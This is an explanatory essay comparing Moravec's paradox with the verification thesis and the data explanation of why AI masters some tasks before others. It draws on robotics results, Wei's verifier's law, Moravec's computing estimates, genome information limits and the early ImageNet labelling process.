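# Moravec's paradox and the verification thesis: two explanations of why AI finds some tasks easy and others hard

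## What each account says and where they conflict

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills easy for people, above all perception and movement, have been hard for machines, while much that is hard for people has been easy for machines. Two results show the contrast. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Eleven months earlier, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had been teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports that this one task took about eight hours of data, and that the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average across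 all the household tasks it tried.

Robots have improved since. The sock challenge was one of fifteen that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025 and expected to last for years. Physical Intelligence completed eleven of them within months, according to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (Scientific American, 2026). *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, folding only white towels. It had a 99.5% success rate and worked at 68% of a human worker's pace. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that, as of October 2026, no robot could reliably take a household's washing from the basket to the ironing board.

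The best-known explanation for this pattern is that people have had far more evolutionary time to get good at handling objects than at proving theorems. A newer idea, the verification thesis, is that AI advances fastest on tasks whose results people or programs can check easily and reliably. The thesis fits theorem proving well, but it is harder to reconcile with AI's difficulty in turning a sock right side out, because anyone can see at a glance whether a sock is inside out.

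### Moravec's observation and his reason for it

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to bring them even to the level of a one-year-old child in seeing and moving about. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether.

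Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a clearer pair of examples. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

So far this is only a claim about which tasks machines managed and when, and it could be true whatever the cause. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that the pattern could partly reflect which tasks researchers find interesting enough to study.

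Moravec also offers an evolutionary explanation. He argues that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for as long as animals have had them, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Engineers who try to reproduce an old skill therefore have to match a very refined design. Old skills feel effortless because they work mostly below consciousness, while a recent skill may feel hard only because brains are still bad at it. Erdil thinks this explanation captures something important but omits that a skill must also have mattered enough for survival and reproduction for selection to keep improving it.

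### How AI systems learn

The computers that did multiplication in the 1950s followed rules that people had written. Most of today's AI is neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the output improves by some measure, and the choice of measure matters a great deal for the verification thesis.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model reads some text, predicts the next word, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the actual next word more likely. By repeating this over a huge amount of text, it learns grammar, facts and much else. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the answers. Robots can also be pretrained, on recordings of many different physical tasks. When Physical Intelligence skipped that stage and started from an ordinary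 model of images and text, its robot completed none of the household tasks.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded examples of people doing a task. Holson describes how this works for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). A person steers the robot, often by moving a second, identical robot that the first one copies, and records a task of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times. A network then learns to mimic the recordings. The method copes well with objects such as towels, which can bunch up in endless ways. But the robot can be no more skilled than the person steering it, who cannot feel what the robot's fingers touch.

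Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely in future. The verifier can be a person, a program or another trained model. The method requires these scores, but no one needs to show the model how to do the task, so it can end up better than any person.

Reinforcement learning is also wasteful, because one score at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which steps contributed to it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that reinforcement learning is terrible but that everything else is much worse.

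### Verifier's law

People noticed the importance of checking before anyone stated it as a law. In March 2025, Alperen Keles's *Verifiability is the Limit* discussed the simple computer games that amateurs were then making by describing them to a language model. The games were impressive partly because a person can test a game by playing it. Finding faults in networking or performance is harder because it takes special test equipment or expert knowledge.

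The best-known version came that July from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei noted that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take much longer to do than to check. Others take longer to check. Anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He concluded that the ease of training an AI system on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He called this verifier's law.

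Wei broke verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

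In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy reached much the same view by asking what an AI system can practise. He wrote that the setting must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that "some automated process" can score each attempt. Efficiency roughly covers Wei's speed and scale. Resetting has no counterpart on Wei's list, perhaps because a mathematics problem doesn't need it. But someone or something has to turn a sock back after every successful attempt.

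The second sentence of Wei's law is nearly impossible to refute because "will be solved by AI" has no date. If a checkable task is still unsolved after thirty years, a defender can reply that AI will solve it eventually, or that it was never possible to solve. Wei does give a rough deadline elsewhere in the essay, where he expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. That prediction could fail, but it covers only those problems.

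The law's first sentence is easier to test. Nobody has units for ease of training or for verifiability, so "proportional" cannot be meant literally, but it does imply an order. If two tasks get similar effort and computing power, AI should solve the more verifiable one first. A highly verifiable task that AI solved late is evidence against the law.

The sentence also applies only to training. A computer that multiplies ten-digit numbers by fixed rules has had no training, so its early success is not evidence for or against the claim. Karpathy covers such cases with a companion rule that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, while trained networks easily automate what people can verify. If he is right, the older half of Moravec's contrast, that 1950s machines could do arithmetic but could not see, depended more on which skills people knew how to write down than on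 checking.

In a sequel, also from November 2025, Keles raised factoring large numbers into primes as a difficulty for the law. A computer can easily check an answer by multiplying the proposed primes together. But as far as anyone knew, the problem had no pattern for a network to learn, and a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it is. Someone who guesses the wrong factors learns almost nothing, while a chess player who loses can compare that game with a better one. Keles concluded that a verifier is useful to the extent that it gives information about progress.

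This is a good objection to a crude form of the thesis but a weaker one to Wei's, because factorisation lacks his fifth property, a graded score. Wei suggested creating such a score by averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts, but this works only if some attempts succeed. When all of them fail, the average is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

A check can therefore be useless to a weak model and valuable to a stronger one. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes successive OpenAI models trying to reproduce an experiment in code. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed when scored as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met, out of fourteen, had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so far off that a verifier would have given them nearly the same score, and the task would have looked like a poor candidate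 for reinforcement learning.

Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power and that its evolutionary story is dubious, but offers the lack of verifiers as one possible reason why AI reasoning has limits. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately, but there is no way to check millions of a model's legal arguments as quickly and accurately.

### The data explanation

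A third account, the data explanation, holds that AI advances fastest where many recorded examples of the skill exist. Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to "data sparsity". The web is full of text about mathematics and law, but nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could put it into words. On this account, the sock was hard because robots had few recordings to learn from. The data explanation is compatible with the others. Erdil combines it with evolution, and expects machines to take over a task earlier if selection has done little to optimise it and if training can draw on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Karpathy gives data a smaller role. Where nothing can score a model's attempts, he thinks progress depends on imitation, which he counts among the "weaker means", or on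 skills learned elsewhere carrying over.

### The apparent conflict

Put side by side, Moravec's observation and the verification thesis seem to contradict each other:

1. AI masters first the tasks whose results are cheap to check.
2. People can check the results of perception at a glance.
3. So AI should have mastered perception early.
4. It did not. By Erdil's dates, machines needed some sixty years longer to find the cats in a photograph than to multiply ten-digit numbers.

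Someone who accepts the evolutionary explanation can easily answer this argument by rejecting its first step. On that view, easy checking may help a little, but the age of a skill matters more, and vision is very old. A defender of the data explanation can respond similarly by pointing to the shortage of labelled pictures. A defender of the verification thesis has to find a different fault, which is that "check" means one thing in the first step and another in the second.

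### Checkable by a person, checkable by a machine

A task is human-checkable if a person can judge a result quickly, though each judgment takes up that person's time. It is machine-checkable if a program can judge very large numbers of results automatically, using few resources for each. Wei's essay shifts from the first sense to the second. One of his examples of easy verification is a large website, which any layperson can try out to see if it works. A few paragraphs later he equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a setting for reinforcement learning, but a layperson trying out a website doesn't provide such a setting. Karpathy writes of an "automated process", which includes only machine checking. Keles meant checking by people from the start, and noted in his sequel that most others now meant checking by computer.

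When a network learning to label photographs labels one "cat", a person can check the label in about a second. If training takes ten million attempts, checking them all would take nearly 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Human checking therefore meets Wei's criteria of objective truth, speed and low noise, but not scale.

To check whether "cat" is the right label for a new photograph, a program would have to recognise cats, and anyone who had such a program would not need to train another. Checking is therefore as hard as solving in this case. Wei gives a similar example from arithmetic, where verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again.

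As addition shows, the lack of a cheap check matters only when people also can't specify the skill. Computers add long numbers well without such a check because people know the rules of addition and can write them into a program. For most of the twentieth century, people could neither write down the rules for recognising a cat nor build a machine to check the answers, so neither of Karpathy's routes to automation was available for vision.

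Wei points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Marking a mathematics competition is trivial with an answer key, and a computer can judge a piece of code with a good set of test cases, without anyone reading the code. For recognizing cats, people can be paid to label a large collection of photographs once, and a program can then compare the network's labels with theirs any number of times. But the labeled photographs are also a set of recorded examples, so the verification thesis and the data explanation both predict progress once they exist. Progress in image recognition alone therefore can't easily show which explanation is right.

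An answer key is little help in training a robot to pair and ball up socks, because every attempt leaves a real sock in a new position that no stored label covers. The robotics company Sunday, which has trained a robot to do this task, points out that a sock can change shape and hide parts of itself in countless ways. This makes the sock hard for a robot hand to manipulate and the result hard for a camera to judge. The attempts also happen in real time, on hardware that wears out. The task therefore does badly on all three of Karpathy's conditions, even though a parent can judge a toddler's attempt from across the room.

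The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is much faster for a machine to check than for a person. It came as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it, while machines checked it in about a day. By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One program in Rubinstein's own check went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

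Even there, experts had to check that the formal statement in Lean expresses the Riemann hypothesis, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Keles makes the broader point that a perfect prover does not guarantee good theorems. In this case the human check was small and people had to do it only once, so the arrangement takes little effort overall.

The argument that the two accounts conflict fails once we distinguish machine-checkable tasks from human-checkable ones. Its first step is plausible only for the machine-checkable kind and its second is true of the human-checkable kind, so the two steps together don't support the conclusion. This removes the apparent contradiction but falls far short of showing that the verification thesis is true.

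It also leaves the thesis open to a new objection, that it is circular. If checking a cat label requires the ability to recognise cats, then "machines could not see because they could not check" comes close to "machines could not see because they could not see". To avoid this, one has to measure the difficulty of checking separately from the success it is meant to explain, for example by asking whether an answer key or an automatic score existed before AI mastered the skill. The difficulty of checking a task may also change over time. Gobano counts its robot's ability to notice its own mistakes as a core part of the system, a kind of machine check on folded cloth that nobody had in Moravec's day.

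The distinction also doesn't rule out the evolutionary explanation. It leaves open why people were unable to write a program that checks for cats. One could answer, as Moravec does, that vision is so old and so far below consciousness that no one can say how it works. If so, the age of a skill would matter because it makes machine checks hard to build, and the two explanations would describe different steps in the same causal process.

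### Four questions for each case

AI's record on eight groups of skills, from checkers to mathematics, gives some purchase on all this. The same four questions apply to each:

1. How old is the skill in evolution?
2. Who or what can check it, and at what cost?
3. How much training data existed?
4. When did AI reach human level?

A towel-folding robot that almost never fails but works at two-thirds of a person's speed has reached human level in reliability but not in speed, so a date for reaching human level means little unless the test is specified.

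The evolutionary explanation predicts that AI will master the newest human skills first, even where checks are poor and data is scarce. Evidence against it would include an old skill that machines learned quickly once a program could score their attempts, or a recent skill that stayed hard because no program could check it. The verification thesis predicts that AI will master skills in the order that easy automatic checks for them become available. The best evidence for it would be a skill that AI mastered early with a good automatic score and hardly any human examples. The best evidence for the data explanation would be a skill that people have recorded in enormous quantity and that AI has mastered even though no program can score it.

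Many cases will not separate the three accounts so neatly, because evolutionarily recent skills such as mathematics and programming also tend to be well recorded and easy for a machine to check. Computing power has also grown through the whole period. If AI mastered skills of every age and kind soon after computers became fast enough for them, the dates would give little support to any of the three accounts.

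## Checkers, logic programs and the evidence Moravec had

When Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, programs had been playing board games and proving theorems for about thirty years. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) describes two game programs that IBM ran on its 704 computer in 1958. The chess program "played atrociously", but Arthur Samuel's checkers program could beat the Connecticut champion Robert Nealey. The checkers program scored positions with a formula that it tuned itself, which made it an early case of machine learning.

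Other programs did well at tasks from the university classroom. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented in 1957, proved theorems in symbolic logic. By the 1960s programs could do symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. STRIPS, a planning program of the 1970s, worked out sequences of actions, such as the moves needed to build a particular stack of blocks.

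Newell later wrote, in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), that each of the major early programs showed that a machine could do one difficult, well-defined task. None of them had common sense. In the late 1960s it seemed that a theorem prover might be the central part of any general AI system, but within a few years it was clear that the provers could manage only trivial problems, and they seemed no closer to doing real mathematics. So Moravec's claim about adult-level performance holds for checkers and intelligence-test questions but not for reasoning in general. Even in checkers, a state champion is weaker than the best players. By Moravec's account, a program has consistently beaten the human world champion only since 1994.

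Moravec's own evidence that perception and movement are hard for machines came from the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. Its program picked out a few dozen corners of objects, estimated how far away each one was, planned a path around the objects, drove the Cart forward one metre and started again. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, each metre took about ten minutes and crossing a room took five hours. Although the Cart was the best anyone had, it blundered every few tens of metres.

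Machine perception was not hopeless everywhere. By the end of the 1980s, as Moravec notes, good programs could read most printed and typewritten text.

### Minsky, Brooks, Pinker and a dissenter

Others noticed the same pattern. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The psychologist Steven Pinker concluded in 1994 that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought his colleagues had gone wrong at the start by taking intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging". They had therefore worked on chess, integration and theorems, and left out things any four-year-old can do, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. In the 1980s Brooks set out to build robots that would only sense and act.

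Five years before Moravec's book came out, Newell called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were hard. He traced this myth to a split in the late 1950s. One group wrote symbol-manipulating programs to solve problems and became the AI community, while another worked on pattern recognition, often with networks that learned. The AI group thought the recognition programs did shallow things and its own programs did deep ones, and in his account the myth grew out of that comparison. By 1971 the main AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

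Newell's account explains how a field could compare its best work on one kind of task with other people's work on another. He gives no evidence that recognition was easier than people believed, and he warns that he was a partisan in this history.

### The evolutionary argument, premise by premise

Moravec's explanation rests on four premises:

1. Natural selection goes on improving a skill for as long as animals depend on it.
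2. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
3. The more selection has improved a skill, the harder it is for engineers to match.
4. A skill feels hard when human brains do it badly, whether or not the underlying problem is hard.

It follows that machines should struggle with what feels effortless and may do well at what feels difficult.

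Age alone doesn't guarantee improvement. Erdil points out that basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information at a far higher rate than people do. He attributes this to weak selection, since an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly. Selection may also reach the best possible design early, after which more time adds nothing. Erdil takes the weak performance of AI on some tasks as a sign that this has not happened, though he grants that the evidence isn't decisive. The argument is also slightly circular, since it relies on the same weak performance that the theory is supposed to explain.

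The dates are a problem too, because abstract thought may not be a separate skill with an age of its own. Moravec called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Narayanan uses this claim to argue against him in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. If reasoning depends on that older knowledge, a computer without it should reason badly. Early systems did reason badly outside closed domains such as chess, so they showed only that reasoning within fixed rules was easy. Much later, I.B.M.'s Watson also did well in demonstrations and then failed in messier settings.

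I would expect a roboticist to doubt the premise about engineers in particular, and Moravec had argued nearly the reverse twelve years earlier.

 

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec observed that octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligent behaviour independently, and that octopuses had also evolved their eyes independently. He reasoned that if blind evolution had produced intelligence several times, engineers should be able to produce it quickly. He compared the problem to flight, where a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but with enough power "a shingle will fly" and engineers can refine the wing later. A long evolutionary history therefore makes a skill hard to reproduce only if no cruder design works.

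The premise about feeling is better supported. People can explain how they add two numbers but not how they recognise a cup. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec said that Newell, Simon and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. This point does not depend on vision being older than chess.

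### Moravec's argument from computing power

The shingle belongs to Moravec's earlier explanation, that computers were far too slow. In his 1976 essay, he compared human vision with the PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to every point. That makes ten billion operations a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 1,000). A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, or 6,250 operations a second, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

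Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would make human equivalence possible for a million dollars by about 1986.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, and thought the computers of the time might achieve it if programmed well enough. He also proposed a test using a slow computer, which should still get the right answer eventually if only speed were missing. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so by McCarthy's reasoning he should have been able to demonstrate the solution. He could not, which suggests that the programs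 were inadequate as well as the computing power.

Moravec's better-known estimate, from the 1998 essay, starts with the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do similar work:

1. The retina reports about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion instructions a second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
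4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100,000 × 1,000, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead, using the essay's counts of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a factor of only 1,000 and a total of one million MIPS. Moravec had used neuron counts in the 1980s. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

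Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's total computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but offered no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate.

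If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS, enough to support human-level perception, in the 2020s. He expected the skills themselves to take longer. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He estimated that at the 1998 rate, the water would cover the peaks within another half century.

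The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected, but robots with human dexterity did not arrive with it. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and Moravec's figure is the low end of that range. Erdil says that a single H100, a chip for training and running AI, has similar raw power. The chip costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind.

The Cart ran on a computer of about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of the speed Moravec thought was needed to match the retina alone. On a machine a thousand times faster, the same program would do its five hours of computing in 18 seconds, but the Cart would still blunder every few tens of metres.

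Differences in computing power also complicate the comparison between games and perception. Moravec estimated that ordinary AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computer companies lent their best machines to chess for the publicity. A robotics program in 1998 ran on around 500 MIPS, a six-thousandth of what Deep Blue had used for chess the year before. Samuel's checkers program did well without that advantage, on less than 1 MIPS, presumably because checkers needs much less computing than sight.

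### What the genome can hold

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". This cannot be literally true, because evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome.

Human DNA has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds this up to a limit of about one gigabyte. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, roughly half the correct figure, which would require each letter to carry only one bit. He adds that a human genome compresses to 4 megabytes because people's DNA is nearly identical. But this compression requires another human genome for comparison, so the 4 megabytes measure how people differ rather than how much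 information goes into building a brain.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, which makes 100 trillion synapses. Specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome would be about 17,000 times too small, so Erdil's slip doesn't change his conclusion.

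A genome can store a complete wiring diagram only for a very simple animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and in an inbred strain the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A mammal's genome has to encode rules instead, for how to lay out a circuit and repeat it, how connections should change with experience, and which instincts to start with. It also specifies the eyes and hands.

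Such rules can achieve a lot. Zador mentions that colts walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later study, proposes that encoding circuits in so small a genome favours simple patterns that an animal can reuse. Erdil interprets the same arithmetic differently. He sees the human brain as a network that learns within one lifetime, and evolution as the process that designs the network and its training method.

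None of this refutes the evolutionary explanation, because a small amount of information can take an enormous search to find. A random twenty-character password takes up almost no space but is practically impossible to guess. Evolution may have needed hundreds of millions of years to find a few hundred megabytes of good rules.

However, the limit weakens the contrast between old and new skills. If evolution mainly passes on a way of learning, the same inheritance may help people learn geometry as well as how to catch a ball. Zador notes that the brain areas for sight and hearing are wired in much the same way, and that much of human intelligence seems to come from elaborating a structure that early mammals already had. He inferred that AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first, after which human intelligence might be a small step. AI has since produced new mathematics without first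 reaching the intelligence of a mouse.

### Erdil's refinement and his forecasts

Erdil's version of the theory focuses on where the brain still has better algorithms than AI. Current systems match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from far more data, so he argues that wherever people remain ahead, their brains must be using data better. He expects this advantage to be largest for skills that are both old and important for reproduction.

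Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests a proxy, the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training. Strong selection leaves everyone at nearly the same level, so no one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. The gap is larger in mathematics, where one person may well be ten times as productive as another. People mistake skills with small gaps for easy ones because nearly everyone performs them about equally well. The wider the gap, the earlier Erdil expects AI to take over the task.

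He treats this as one signal among many, and some cases don't fit it well. Great violin students play far better than ordinary ones even after equal practice, yet playing the violin depends on fine control of the hands. If selection shaped hands in general and not violin playing, that could explain the gap, but then we can no longer use the proxy to predict which skills will be hard.

In December 2024 Erdil made these forecasts of what AI would partly or fully automate before other work:

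- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, musical compositions and digital images
- substantial parts of senior management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them

He expected machines to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He did not expect this for all in-person work, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

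The forecast about mathematics already looks good, but verifier's law leads to the same prediction, as it does for much of software. Novels and management are better tests because the two explanations disagree about them. Erdil expects early progress in both because the best novelists and managers far exceed the median. Under the verification thesis, progress should be slow because no program can reliably score a novel or a corporate strategy.

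### Narayanan's selection objection

Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. Nobody has compared how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines. AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, because people show that these tasks are possible. They are also interested in tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because those are useful. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices.

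A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each cell:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

Each task gets one score for people and one for AI, with 1 for hard and 0 for easy. Half the tasks are hard for people, half are hard for AI, and a quarter are hard for both. The covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the correlation is zero. Knowing that people find a task hard therefore doesn't help predict whether AI will find it hard.

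If researchers drop the tasks that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both, 50 remain. Half of these are hard for people and half for AI, but none are hard for both, so the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.5 each, gives a correlation of −1. The selection alone has produced a perfect Moravec's paradox. If researchers instead keep five tasks from each of the two dropped groups, the correlation is still about −0.67.

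This shows only that selection could have had this effect. The equal cells are an assumption, and there is no natural way to count tasks. The objection is also stronger against the general rule than against Moravec's original contrast. The Cart took five hours to cross a room regardless of which tasks are sampled, and the fact that a one-year-old could do better needs an explanation even if the overall correlation is zero.

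Some of Narayanan's examples of hard tasks have become easier for AI. Early in 2026 he described AI that could replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research as "still very much unsolved". AI has since advanced a long way in research mathematics, at least, as shown by the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude that November. Folding clothes, which he used as a stock example of a hard task for robots, has become easier in part, since a robot can now fold white towels for a whole shift. Building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure to collect the energy of a star, is still hard for both humans and AI.

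These moves can change the correlation, because the cells describe AI at one moment. If five of the 25 tasks that are hard for both become easy for AI, the correlation in the full sample falls from zero to about −0.1. If five tasks that people find easy then become easy for AI too, as recognising objects did after 2012, it returns to zero. To test Moravec's paradox fairly, researchers would therefore need to follow a fixed list of tasks and record which ones machines master first.

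### The same objection to verifier's law

Wei's evidence has a similar weakness. He supports verifier's law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four criteria, because tests that don't meet them are unlikely to become popular. Since the sample contains almost no hard-to-check tasks, it can show that AI does well when checking is easy, but not that AI does worse when checking is hard.

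The missing half of the sample would have to come from work that people judge. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* suggests entering AI systems in existing contests, such as short-story competitions and best-paper awards, or submitting their articles to law reviews. The results would be messier than a benchmark score, but unlike another solved benchmark, they could count against Wei's law.

### What the early programs can settle

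The early successes were recent human skills, as Moravec's explanation requires, but they were also easy for a machine to check. The rules of checkers determine who has won. A program can check a proof in symbolic logic line by line, and it can check an integral by differentiating the answer, which is a mechanical procedure. STRIPS could use its model of the blocks to check whether a plan reached its goal. The Cart had no such check, because no program had a correct map of the room to compare with its estimates. Both explanations therefore predict the same order of difficulty, so these examples can't show which one is right.

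It is also weak evidence for verifier's law in particular, because the law concerns training, and people wrote most of these programs by hand. Samuel's checkers program is the exception, and it fits the law well.

| | Checkers, logic and integration | Crossing a room |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Recent; Moravec dates abstract thought to less than 100,000 years ago | Hundreds of millions of years |
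| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A program, almost free | A person watching the robot, in real time |
| How much training data existed? | Very little, and most programs used none | None that the Cart used |
| When did AI reach human level? | Checkers: a state champion's level with Samuel's program, the world champion's in 1994. Logic and integration: classroom problems by the 1960s | Not by 1988 |

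## Recognising objects and distorted text

In 1988 programs could read print, but they could not name the objects in an ordinary photograph. By 2015 a neural network made fewer mistakes at this than a trained person, at least on the standard test. Object recognition was the first evolutionarily old skill in which machines caught up with people, and the records are good enough to study what changed between those years.

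### How ImageNet stored human judgments

The standard test came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean pictures for most of the 80,000 concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The labels came about as follows:

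1. A program sent the name of a category, such as "whippet", to several image search engines, along with variants such as "whippet dog" and translations into other languages.
2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw a batch of the pictures it found and a definition of the category. They marked the pictures that contained one.
3. Several workers voted on each picture. At least ten people first voted on a sample from each category, to find out how much agreement it needed. A Burmese cat might take five votes, a plain cat far fewer.
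4. A picture entered the collection once its votes made the label likely enough to be right.

When the researchers went through 1,500 of the test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The workers only had to check an answer, because a search engine had already suggested that the picture might show a whippet. Naming an object from scratch is slower. In a test by Russakovsky and colleagues, trained people took about a minute per picture on average to choose from a list of 1,000 categories. Some pictures took a moment, but a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes. So even in perception, people can find it easier to check an answer than to produce one.

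### How a network learns from the labels

From 2010, research groups competed each year on a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. A server graded their programs on other pictures, whose labels the organisers normally kept secret. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

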